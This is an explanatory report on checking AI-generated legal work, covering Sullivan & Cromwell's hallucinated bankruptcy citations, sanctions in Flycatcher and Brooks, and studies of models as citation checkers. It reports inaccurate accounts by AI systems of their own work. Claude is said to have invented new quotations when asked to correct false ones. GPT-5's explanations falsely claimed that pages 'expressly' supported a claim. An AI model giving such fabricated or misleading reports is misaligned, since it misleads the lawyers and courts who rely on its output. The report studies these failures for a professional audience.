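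The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI, and suggests tiredness, time pressure and too much deference to the tool as reasons. The remedy depends on the cause. A tired student needs a break before she revises, while one who defers too much needs to compare the AI's changes with her own wording and reject the bad ones. An edit that makes a sentence smoother can also make it false, for example by changing "the court suggested" to "the court held". A lawyer who checked her citations before the edit would have to check that sentence again.

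### The verification-value paradox

Magesh and colleagues write that a lawyer using a research tool must either check every statement and citation by hand, which uses up time the tool was supposed to save, or rely on output whose risks she does not know. They also quote a report on law firms' assessments of AI products, which found that the need to review the output made any efficiency gains hard to measure. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj calls this problem the verification-value paradox.

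Whether checking uses up the benefit is a matter of arithmetic:

time left over = time saved on the draft − (citations × minutes per check) − time spent looking for missing authorities

Suppose a lawyer writing a brief without AI would spend three hours searching, five hours reading the 20 cases she cites (15 minutes each), and two hours writing, for a total of ten hours. With AI, she has a draft that cites 20 cases after one hour, so she has saved nine hours before any checking.

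| What she checks | Time spent checking | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 9 hours |
| That each case exists, at 2 minutes each | 40 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| That each case supports the brief, at 15 minutes each | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| The same, plus a full search for missing authorities | 8 hours | 1 hour |

If she reads every case but does not search for others, she breaks even at 27 minutes per case. If she also searches, she breaks even at 18 minutes. The number of citations matters as much as the time per check. If the AI draft cited 30 cases instead of 20, the full set of checks would take ten and a half hours, and she would have saved time by writing the brief herself.

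The numbers are invented, but they show where the savings come from. Of the nine hours saved in the first row, five came from not reading the cases. Under *Noland* and *Whiting*, she had to read them. Another three hours came from not searching. In this example, a lawyer who does everything the rules require saves only the one hour on writing. The paradox is therefore strongest for a lawyer who expected AI to do her research, and weaker for one who mainly wanted help with writing.

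The same question applies to the productivity gains in "AI-Powered Lawyering". Suppose a memo with eight citations takes three hours without AI. A productivity gain of 50% to 130% would save between 60 and about 100 minutes. That saving is real if the students checked their sources within the recorded time, but if they didn't, reading the eight cases at 15 minutes each would take two hours and eliminate it.

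AI can improve a brief as well as save time. If it makes the argument 10% or 20% better, a client might gladly pay for the same number of hours as before. But a better argument can still lose if it rests on a misdescribed case, so the lawyer has to check the cases anyway.

### Tasks that are cheaper to check than to do

A research tool can still save time when most of its suggestions are wrong, if a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Suppose a lawyer needs a decision excusing a late appeal because the client was in hospital. Keyword searches might take her two hours. A research tool suggests five cases, and she reads each for ten minutes. Three are useless, but the other two are what she needed, and she has saved more than an hour. Magesh and colleagues likewise accept that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool may be valuable for starting a line of research, despite their hidden errors.

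Checking is also easier when the lawyer has everything she needs in front of her. In "AI-Powered Lawyering", analysing a complaint was one of the tasks with the largest productivity gains. A lawyer can check a summary of a complaint against the complaint itself, without searching a state's law. She saves the most time when the tool gives a page reference for each statement. If it reports that a witness mentioned faulty brakes on page 212 of a 400-page transcript, she can confirm this in a minute.

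It would take her more work to confirm that page 212 is the only place where the witness mentioned them, because she would have to read the transcript or run her own searches. Legal research has many claims of this kind, such as "no court in this state has decided the question" or "this is still the leading case". A tool can produce either sentence in seconds, but a lawyer can confirm it only with a full search, like the one that leads to *Ortega* in the earlier deposit example.

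## Sullivan &amp; Cromwell's bankruptcy motion: a policy, training and a second review that failed

The students in these trials worked alone, but a large law firm can write a verification policy, train its lawyers to follow it and have several people check a filing. Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, had a policy, compulsory training and a process for reviewing citations, but in April 2026 it filed a bankruptcy motion containing AI hallucinations.

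### The motion and the firm's safeguards

The firm represented liquidators whom a British Virgin Islands court had put in charge of 30 companies linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors have charged the group's chairman, Chen Zhi, over an investment fraud run from forced-labour compounds, and the group denies that he did anything wrong. The liquidators wanted help under Chapter 15, the part of American bankruptcy law that deals with foreign insolvency cases. On 9 April, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion asking a US bankruptcy court to protect assets in the United States and let the liquidators demand documents before it decided whether to recognise the foreign case. In part of the motion, the firm asked the court to act *ex parte*, without first hearing from the other side.

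On the evening of Thursday 16 April, Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, learned that the motion contained inaccurate citations. He wrote to Judge Martin Glenn two days later. Most of the public account is the firm's own, taken from that letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

According to Dietderich, lawyers had to complete two training modules before the firm gave them access to generative AI tools, and the firm tracked who had finished. The modules covered invented cases, misread authorities and inaccurate quotations, and included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm's office manual required lawyers to independently check every answer and citation from an AI program, on small points as well as on substance. As written, these rules are stricter than the ABA's Opinion 512, which accepts less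 checking for some tools and tasks.

Dietderich admitted that the team had not followed the AI policy when it prepared the motion. That breach explains less about the errors than it seems to, because a policy that tells lawyers to check everything makes almost any AI error look like a breach, whatever caused it. The firm recorded who had completed the training, but Dietderich mentioned no record of who had checked which citation.

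The firm also had a general process for reviewing citations, whether or not AI had produced them. The review missed the AI errors and others that people had wholly or partly caused. Insurance Journal, which carried a Reuters report, calls it a "secondary review process", but Dietderich did not use the word "secondary". He also did not say who reviewed the citations, when they did it or whether they opened the cases.

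Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) describes the traditional method: a junior lawyer prints out the cases and checks the brief against them, then a more senior associate does the same. The article assumes that the firm used this method, but the letter does not confirm it.

### The 42 corrections

Dietderich attached a list of corrections, Schedule A, with 42 entries. Of these, 21 concern the motion and 21 concern five other documents that the firm had filed in the same case. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* wrongly places all 42 inaccuracies in the motion. Each entry covers one paragraph or footnote, and some correct several mistakes, so the schedule corrects more than 42 individual errors.

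Dietderich blamed both AI and people for the errors in the motion, but he did not give a cause for each of the 21 entries, so nobody outside the firm can say how many were hallucinations.

Many of the entries correct page numbers. The firm had to correct the page it cited from one decision, *In re BYJU's Alpha*, in four paragraphs of the motion. A reviewer who opened the decision to check one of those citations would have had good reason to check the others.

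At least five entries change what the motion said a source contained. For example, the motion quoted the court in *In re Team Systems International* as finding that the defendants' conduct had obscured what happened to the assets. The corrected version quotes the court's "cause for concern" that assets might be moved or concealed. This makes the case weaker support for an emergency order, because the corrected quotation describes a risk of concealment rather than concealment that had already happened.

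Another entry concerns section 1519 of the Bankruptcy Code, the provision the motion relied on. The original quoted section 1519(b) as permitting relief "on an ex parte basis". The firm deleted this claim, but the companies opposing the motion had already objected that the Code contains no such language, as Glenn records in his *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*. The false quotation appeared to expressly authorize what the firm was asking the court to do. A reviewer could have found the error by reading that one section of the statute.

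The motion also cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). Checking that each cited case existed would have caught that error, but not the false quotations.

Dietderich wrote that the firm did not believe AI had caused the errors in the other five documents, and he called most of the errors clerical. One sworn statement confused a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a procedural rule about a 14-day delay. Another correction replaces the subtitles of two reports on scam compounds, by the United Nations and Amnesty International. Above the Law treats the wrong subtitles as ordinary human mistakes, and they may be, but an outsider cannot tell whether they came from a lawyer's memory, an earlier draft or a chatbot.

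### How the errors came to light

Boies Schiller Flexner, opposing counsel for 25 of the Prince companies, found the problem and told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and misdescribed authorities. Boies Schiller identified only some of the errors, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell then re-reviewed everything it had filed in the case and presumably found the rest that way.

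Dietderich called Boies Schiller on the Friday to thank its lawyers and apologise. On the Saturday, Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected motion and a copy with the changes marked. Dietderich accepted responsibility for the failure and said the firm was investigating how it happened and considering changes to its training and review.

On 23 April, Judge Glenn granted the corrected motion. He did not mention AI errors or sanctions in his ruling. He cited several of the decisions in Schedule A, including *In re Soundview Elite*, for which the firm had first given the wrong volume and year. At least some of the authorities were useful once the firm cited them properly.

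Above the Law says the errors set the liquidators back a couple of weeks. The judge's ruling does not attribute any delay to the errors, and he also had two sets of objections to resolve. He had not yet decided whether to recognise the foreign case, which the court recognised on 11 June. Sullivan & Cromwell still represented the liquidators in July, according to its *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

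In the letter, Dietderich did not name the AI tool, say whether the firm had approved it, or identify the person who used it. A lawyer who used an approved tool should have completed the training, since access depended on it, but the firm's access rule could not have stopped her from using a chatbot on her own account. A firm would fix these two problems differently. Sullivan & Cromwell has also not disclosed whether it disciplined anyone.

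### How two reviewers can miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers each have a catch rate of 80%. If they work independently, the second catches 80% of the errors that the first missed, and only 4% get through. If the second relies completely on the first, she catches nothing new, and 20% get through. The general formula is:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those the second also misses

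This is 4% (0.2 × 0.2) with independent reviewers and 20% (0.2 × 1) with complete reliance. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical draft with 25 errors.

| How the reviewers work | Expected errors left |
|---|---|
| One reviewer catches 80% | 5 |
| Two reviewers each catch 80%, independently | 1 |
| The second checks half the citations afresh and trusts the first on the rest | 3 |
| The second trusts the first on everything | 5 |
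| Both check only that the cases exist, and 20 of the 25 errors are fake cases | 5 |
| Both work independently, but each catches only 60% because she expects the other to find the rest | 4 |

Reviewers can miss the same errors even when they work independently. However many careful people review a brief, they will miss every misrepresentation of a real case if they check only that each case exists. A second check by an AI tool, as in the Flycatcher brief, can have the same weakness if both tools make similar mistakes.

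Adding a second reviewer can also make the first less careful. If each catches 60% of the errors, the pair does only slightly better than one person who catches 80%. If each catches less than about 55%, the pair does worse than that one person.

The review of the Prince motion probably caught far fewer than 80% of the errors. If each of the 21 entries counts as one error, a reviewer who catches 80% would leave that many only if the draft had contained about 105, and two such reviewers working independently only if it had contained about 525. The motion has little more than 60 numbered paragraphs, if its last correction is near the end. If the draft had instead contained 30 errors, the review would have caught nine of them, or 30%. Some of the entries fix only capital letters or brackets, which a reviewer might have let pass, but the invented quotation from section 1519 was a substantive error.

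### Deadlines, divided work and polished drafts

Dietderich did not explain why the review failed, so any explanation is an inference from the circumstances.

The lawyers were probably in a hurry. The British Virgin Islands court was due to hear the liquidation case on 16 and 17 April, and the opposing companies complained that the liquidators had waited until a week before their authority might expire. The liquidators' counsel replied that they had been waiting for regulatory licences. A lawyer rushing to file an emergency motion may check the argument first and run out of time to check the citations.

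However, the liquidators had been in place since January, so lawyers could have done at least some of the legal research earlier. After Boies Schiller's warning, Sullivan & Cromwell re-reviewed its filings and listed the corrections between Thursday evening and Saturday. The checking was therefore manageable, although the firm may have put more people on it than it would for a normal filing.

Divided responsibility could also have contributed. Judge Glenn's ruling lists five Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers, and others may have worked on the draft. Suppose an associate quotes a case and expects the citation reviewer to catch any mistake. The reviewer checks only the citation's format, assuming the associate has read the case. The partner edits the argument, assuming both have done their jobs. All three have reviewed the motion, but none has compared the quotation with the opinion.

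Senior lawyers often read a draft for argument and style, and false citations can easily survive that kind of review. The sentence about section 1519(b) was clear and fitted the argument. It also concerned a statute the team must have known well, and lawyers may be less likely to recheck a familiar provision.

Above the Law suggests that people edit more lightly once AI has written the draft. This is the writer's opinion, and he admits he does not know how much of the firm's process AI handled. But light editing would be tempting if the draft was as polished as the AI-assisted work in the Minnesota and Michigan trial.

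Boies Schiller had good reason to distrust the motion, but its own lawyers have missed AI errors made by someone on their own side. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) describes a proposed class action against Amazon in which a lawyer from another firm used generative AI and her co-counsel at Boies Schiller failed to catch the hallucinated content. In a case against the Church of Scientology, the church's lawyers pointed out errors in a Boies Schiller brief, according to the ABA Journal's *Citation errors and hallucinated case turn up in Boies Schiller brief*.

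These three cases are consistent with people checking an opponent's work more sceptically than a colleague's. But three cases are weak evidence, and they may have involved different lawyers within the firm.

### Policies, signatures and opponents in other cases

Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* as a case in which a written verification policy failed. As with the Prince motion, lawyers were told to verify, but the policy did not ensure that anyone did.

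A policy may also fail to reach the person who writes the document, so a lawyer still has to check the work. In *Reddy v. Saroya*, a Calgary lawyer who had banned AI tools at the firm used an outside contractor to draft a written argument that contained hallucinated citations. The Alberta Court of Appeal held the lawyer ultimately responsible, as Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

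Several signatures on a brief can also make it look as though it was reviewed more than once. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock* (2026), Sandeep Seth used ChatGPT to help write briefs for a federal court in Kansas, and three other lawyers signed off on them without checking, so their approval added no review. The judge fined the four lawyers a total of $12,000, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* Seth told Reuters that firms should not use AI without strict policies, but Sullivan & Cromwell had such policies when it filed the Prince motion.

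The Kansas judge fined the co-signers, which gave lawyers a reason not to rely on the drafter. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with one lawyer, finding that three had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities but sanctioning only two. The third was local counsel, a lawyer based near the court who works with a team from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The leniency may have been fair, but if local counsel can expect it, they have less reason to insist on receiving a brief early enough to read the cases.

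Once a brief is filed, opposing lawyers can catch errors its authors missed. They did so in the Prince case but not in *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, decided on 30 March 2026. In that appeal, a lawyer copied two fake cases from another brief and also included a false quotation. At oral argument he denied using AI. He later admitted the copying and apologised for not verifying the cases.

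The judges admonished him but imposed no further sanction, because the errors were unintentional, he was contrite, and nobody disputed the legal standard he had cited the cases for. They also said the opposing lawyers' failure to notice the errors gave them pause, "albeit to a lesser degree", according to Mondaq. They did not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief.

The opposing lawyers may have missed the fake cases because they accepted the legal standard those cases were cited for and had little reason to look them up. In the Prince case, by contrast, the opposing companies had to read section 1519 because they were contesting the court's power to act *ex parte*. If this is typical, opponents will catch more errors on disputed points than in the routine parts of a brief, where lawyers are also most likely to copy old text.

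### The catches that nobody sees

A fair assessment of policies and second review has to include the errors they stop. When a reviewer finds a fake case before filing, she deletes it, and no judge or journalist hears about it.

Suppose a firm prepares 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year and 50 of them contain a fake case. If reviewers fix 49, one flawed brief reaches a court. Another firm has no review, but only one of its drafts contains a fake case. The two firms have the same public record, even though review prevented 49 bad filings at the first. The Prince motion, *Withers*, *Lexos* and *Dec* therefore cannot show how often review works.

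Training may also help in ways that are hard to see. Sullivan & Cromwell's modules may have led many of its lawyers to open cases they would otherwise have trusted. The Prince motion is only one of the firm's many filings, so its failure is not a reason for another firm to abandon training.

The firm's re-review gives some direct evidence that people can find these errors. Its lawyers corrected dozens of passages in about two days, including small mistakes in documents where they did not suspect AI. But they already knew the motion was defective and that the judge and the opposing lawyers would read their list of corrections. Someone reviewing a routine filing has no such warning and may well catch fewer errors. No one outside the firm has published a check of whether the list is complete.

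A firm could test whether its second review was worthwhile by recording which errors each reviewer found before filing. The second review would be justified if it regularly caught misquotations that the first had missed. If it caught only punctuation errors, the firm would have reason to ask whether the second reviewer was opening the cited cases. Dietderich gave the court no figures on the errors each reviewer found.

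## Using AI to check AI citations: the Flycatcher brief and a test of fourteen model configurations

In June 2025, Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review before filing it. An AI program can look like a cheap substitute for a second reviewer to a lawyer who works alone and has no colleague to check a brief.

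### Three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher*

Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a trademark suit by the toy company Flycatcher, and filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against his client. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), Judge Failla pieced together Feldman's account of how he prepared it. He took cases from folders built up over the years and from searches on Google and vLex. He could have checked them on Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he did not have time to go. Instead he ran some of the arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [it] through AI to check again". He admitted under oath that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

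Feldman suggested that the automated review had introduced the fake citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe him, and found that he had used AI to generate the cases and had never verified them. She added that even on his own account he had broken Rule 11, because he had not read the cases he cited.

The opinion does not record what the three programs returned, so the case cannot show how well any of them detects fake citations. Feldman may have asked for help with the argument rather than the citations, ignored warnings, or skipped a round. But three effective checks would be unlikely to leave 14 fakes. If each round had independently removed half the fakes, he would have had to start with 112 to end up with 14.

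Joel MacMull, the lawyer who caught the errors, represented a co-defendant that had filed its own motion to dismiss the same complaint. Two days after Feldman filed, MacMull emailed him a list of the faulty citations and asked him to withdraw the brief. He had found at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive subscription, and asked MacMull to "run" a corrected draft. MacMull took this as a request to check the citations, refused, and told the court.

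Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his response, Feldman compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca* that does not appear in that decision. Failla found the words in a law firm's article about the case. Feldman said he had used Google's NotebookLM to review this response too.

In August, two weeks before the sanctions hearing, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, supposedly a federal appeals decision at page 49 of volume 908. That page is from an opinion about a criminal conviction. He had meant a different *Himmelstein* case, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter. To defend the citation, he sent the court a screenshot of a real credit-reporting case with a nearly identical name but a different citation.

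On 5 February 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, which therefore lost without a ruling on its arguments. She found bad faith because Feldman either knew that his method would probably produce false citations or avoided finding out. She faulted him for choosing flawed ways of checking, refusing to verify his filings even after warnings, and giving evasive answers, but she did not object to lawyers using AI for research and writing. She also said that a lawyer in his position should not cite anything he cannot verify.

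In October she ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). Feldman argued that MacMull's work had been unnecessary, but the judge answered that courts depend on lawyers to report false citations. She did cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman had limited means. That cut and the $575 hourly rate imply about 73 hours of work, including the fee application, while Feldman could have looked up all 60 cases in two hours at two minutes each.

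### Claude's corrections in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*

Paul Wilkins, the Louisiana lawyer mentioned earlier, represented an injured man suing the hardware chain Lowe's. He had Claude draft a brief about which evidence the jury should hear. When his law clerk found invented quotations in it, Wilkins asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. Claude had instead invented more material, the judge wrote in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026).

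The clerk's review had succeeded, but it covered a draft that Wilkins never filed. A check applies only to the version checked, so a person has to review the text again after the last AI edit. The reviewer should compare the two versions in full, since the program may also have changed sentences that nobody asked it to change. The safest way to fix a false quotation is to copy the real words from the case or delete the sentence. Wilkins instead asked the program that had invented the quotations to replace them, which risked adding more false ones.

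Despite the errors, Judge Edwards (2026) granted part of the motion in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* in April. In May he fined Wilkins and, according to The Straits Times, ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice. Wilkins promised that in future "a human with a law degree" would make the final check of every citation and quotation, which puts the human check after the program's changes.

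### How Verma tested the models

Feldman and Wilkins both used AI carelessly, so their cases do not show how well a model can check citations when set up properly. Verma (2026) tested this in *Is this Citation on Point?* using thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of fourteen configurations. Verma works at Bloomberg, whose legal arm sells research tools.

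He gave each model a paragraph from a legal document with one citation marked. The model also received the text of the cited page if the citation had a pinpoint, or the whole case if it did not. It had to say whether the source supported the statement, yes or no, and give a reason. This is a support check under favourable conditions, because the model did not have to find the case or the page.

Verma treated the original citations as correct and altered them in three ways:

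- At the easy level, he replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- At the medium level, he replaced it with another case cited earlier in the same document, so the topic was often similar.
- At the hard level, he kept the case and changed only the pinpoint.

One hard example concerns a rule that courts must analyse a company's statements "in context". The correct citation is to page 364 of a decision about bonds for a Donald Trump casino. Verma changed the page number to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City.

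Verma drew about 2,000 citations from CLERC, a collection of court opinions, and about 750 from BriefMe, a collection of Supreme Court briefs. BriefMe lacks the preceding paragraphs he needed for the medium level, so he ran that level only on court opinions. He kept only citations to cases that directly support a legal claim. He left out statutes, so his test would not have covered the invented quotation from section 1519 of the Bankruptcy Code in the Prince motion.

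Changing a page number does not guarantee a wrong citation, because a court may make the same point twice. To see how often this happened, Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected answers. On average, the analysts agreed with the expected answers on 88% of the citations from court opinions and 84% of those from briefs. All three analysts judged ten of the citations in each collection, and they were unanimous on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs.

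The samples were small. One analyst also disagreed with the expected answer for 30% of the citations from briefs, so some of the "errors" that models missed may have been acceptable citations. But this level of disagreement is far too low to explain why the models missed around half of the wrong pinpoints in court opinions.

### What the models caught

The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the medium-level errors. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pinpoints in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma suggests that the mismatch with a wrong page is more obvious in briefs because they make narrower claims, but he did not test this. BriefMe contains only 145 pinpoint citations, so chance alone could move a model's result on briefs by six to eight percentage points.

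In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong pinpoint, its explanation included a false claim that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" contained supporting words. In the casino example, the explanation quoted a sentence about considering statements in context, but the page GPT-5 was given was about competition for customers. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

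Many of the passages quoted the cited case directly. In 92% of the quoting passages that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary word search would have found the problem.

Verma concludes that the models accept a page because it is on the right topic, without checking that it supports the specific claim. The results at the three levels fit this explanation, since the models did worse as the substitute became more similar to the original. Verma did not test human reviewers on the same citations, so his results don't show whether the models do better or worse than people.

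### False alarms and the stricter prompt

The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of correct citations that the model flags. The table gives both rates for five of the configurations, tested on court opinions. The last two columns show the results when Verma gave the models stricter instructions.

| Model | Wrong pinpoints caught | False alarms | Caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
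|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4o had the highest catch rate of the fourteen configurations, but it flagged a third of the good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms and the lowest catch rate. A model can still catch more errors without raising more false alarms. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught almost as many errors as GPT-4o and raised far fewer false alarms. Reasoning increased GPT-5.4's catch rate from 48.5% to 59.8% and slightly reduced its false alarms.

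Under the stricter prompt, the model had to check that any quoted words appear on the page and that the page supports the specific claim, and it was not to report that a page states something unless the words are there. Verma also added an example of a citation to the right case but the wrong page. Across all the models, catch rates for wrong pinpoints rose by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. False alarms rose by 1 to 25 points.

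Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more suspicious of every citation but no better at telling good ones from bad. That fits GPT-5.4 with reasoning, which flagged wrong pinpoints 4.6 times as often as correct citations before the prompt was tightened and 3.8 times as often afterward. But the same ratio rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.6, from about nine to ten. A firm considering the stricter prompt would have to test it on the model it plans to use.

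### A brief with 50 pinpoints

Suppose that a lawyer runs GPT-5.4 with reasoning on a document with 50 pinpoint citations, five of them wrong. At Verma's rates for court opinions, she can expect the model to:

- flag about three of the five wrong citations (5 × 0.598)
- flag about six of the 45 correct ones (45 × 0.131)
- miss two wrong citations, which remain among the 41 it did not flag

If she reads only the nine flagged citations, at 15 minutes each, she spends a little over two hours instead of twelve and a half. One in three of the flagged citations is wrong, compared with one in ten overall, but about one in twenty of the unflagged citations is wrong too. If the model catches each one independently, the chance that it catches all five errors is only 8%.

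With the stricter prompt, the model would flag about twelve citations and miss between one and two errors. She would spend nearly an hour longer reading and would catch two more errors for every three such documents. The extra time is worthwhile for a filed brief, because a false alarm takes her 15 minutes to check and a missed error can cost thousands of dollars.

A carefully drafted brief has fewer errors, so a larger share of its flags will be false alarms. If only one of the 50 citations were wrong, about one flag in twelve would be right, and a lawyer who had just read six good citations in a row might start to dismiss the flags. The false alarm rate in this example is also approximate, because Verma appears to have measured it on all the correct citations, including those without a pinpoint. The rate for pinpoints alone may differ.

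### Artificial errors and newer models

Verma does not claim that his altered citations resemble the mistakes AI tools make. A wrong pinpoint can be a minor error. If the casino decision states the rule on page 364, a lawyer who cites page 371 still has the law right. Many of the entries that Sullivan & Cromwell corrected in the Prince motion were errors of this kind. A citation misrepresents a case when no page of the case supports the claim. The test shows that models often accept a page that does not support a statement, but it can't show how often they would accept a case that doesn't support the statement on any page.

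Verma also tested a more realistic error by replacing the cited case with one that the cited case discusses only to criticise or to set aside as different. He writes that such errors may be even harder to detect than wrong pinpoints, but the models caught between 68% and 100% of them with the standard prompt, which suggests the opposite. He had only about 35 examples of each kind, so neither conclusion is secure.

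Newer models may do better, but in the test they did not always beat older ones. GPT-5 caught far more wrong pinpoints than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 without reasoning caught fewer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Checkers that can search

Verma gave each model the right text, but a lawyer would usually want the program to find it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI agents, programs that take a series of steps on their own. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. The researchers inserted errors into excerpts from federal appeals briefs and added AI-written summaries of real cases, for a total of 1,300 items. They tested the agents on 390 of these.

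GPT-5 found 84% of the errors when it could search and 58% when it could not. But only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the newer model Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were right.

The researchers tested five models in their own search system. All but the smallest found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and more than 80% of the citations that paired one case's name with another's number. GPT-5 also caught 95% of the quotations in which the researchers had changed a word or two, but only 53% of the wrong pinpoint citations, partly because free copies of opinions often lack page numbers.

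Its 83% catch rate for misrepresentations compares well with Verma's results, but many of the misrepresentations came from a set of 300 AI-written case summaries, 258 of which were wrong. A model that flagged everything as wrong would also have scored well.

The agents also flagged real cases that CourtListener does not hold. Of 132 such citations, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. A person representing herself, who cannot look the case up on Westlaw, might delete a good authority because of one of these flags.

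The agents did not always check every citation. Liu and colleagues allowed 30 steps per excerpt, and GPT-5 ran out of steps on 30% of the excerpts, although half the excerpts had no more than two citations. In other cases it stopped early. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. If a program lists only the problems it found, a lawyer cannot tell which of the remaining citations it checked.

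### What a reviewer can leave to a machine

Machines are most useful for checking whether cited cases exist. A program can look up every citation in a database and report any that do not match, without using a language model. This would have exposed the 14 fake cases in Feldman's brief if the database was reasonably complete. Liu and colleagues found that their agents also caught more than ten citation typos in briefs that lawyers had filed before AI drafting. When the program cannot find a case, the reviewer has to look elsewhere before concluding that it is fake.

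Software can also search each cited opinion for the quoted words. A match shows that the words appear in the opinion, but not that the court adopted them, so this check would miss the error about *Bragg v. Linden Research*.

For the support check, the reviewer can use a model's flags to decide what to read first. If she has two hours before a deadline, starting with the nine flagged citations in the example will probably reveal more errors than starting at page one. The danger is that she will treat the other 41 as checked. In a filing, *Noland* and *Whiting* require her to read those cases too, so the flags change only the order of her reading. For an internal memo, she might reasonably stop after the flagged ones and tell her supervisor which citations nobody has read.

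She should not accept a model's explanation as proof. She can ask it to copy the supporting sentence, then search for that sentence in the opinion herself. In the casino example, this would have exposed GPT-5's invented quotation in seconds. She should also make sure that the program reports problems without editing the draft, so that it cannot introduce new errors as Claude did in *Brooks*. Damien Charlotin, who is testing his own AI checker, told AFP that he cannot guarantee it will not make mistakes, according to The Straits Times.

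A clean report also gives no evidence about whether any authorities are missing, as *Ortega* was in the deposit example. Verma and Liu and colleagues asked the models to judge only the citations they were given.

A lawyer can use the same tools on the other side's brief. She has no duty to read every case it cites, so a quick screen may find fakes she would otherwise miss. Greenberg Traurig points out that the *Flycatcher* fee award gives her a financial reason to look. Verma notes that the court in *Noland* refused to make the offending lawyer pay the other side because the other side's lawyers had not reported the fabricated citations. But she must confirm each flag herself before she accuses anyone, since most of GPT-5's flags in the Princeton test were wrong.

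## When judges and court staff review machine output

When both sides of a case have lawyers, each can catch the other's false citations. In most debt collection cases in Los Angeles, the defendant never responds, so court staff are often the only people who check the plaintiff's papers. In 2026, researchers at Stanford published a trial of an AI tool designed to help with that check.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

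A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. There is no trial, but the plaintiff still has to prove certain facts on paper. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. The paper estimates that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request, although they have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

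To find out how often this review fails, the researchers audited 188 cases where the court had granted a default judgment. All the plaintiffs were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders. In 4% of the cases, the court should have refused the judgment, for example because the plaintiff had sued too late. In 10% it should have awarded less money, and in 32% the plaintiff should have corrected its papers first. At 30,000 requests a year, a 4% rate would mean about 1,200 judgments the court should have refused.

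The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build the Default Assistant. For each requirement, the program finds the pages most likely to matter, and a language model copies out the relevant quotations and tables. The program then searches the original file for each one and discards any it cannot find. Based on the rest, the model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why. The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotations, with links to the pages they came from.

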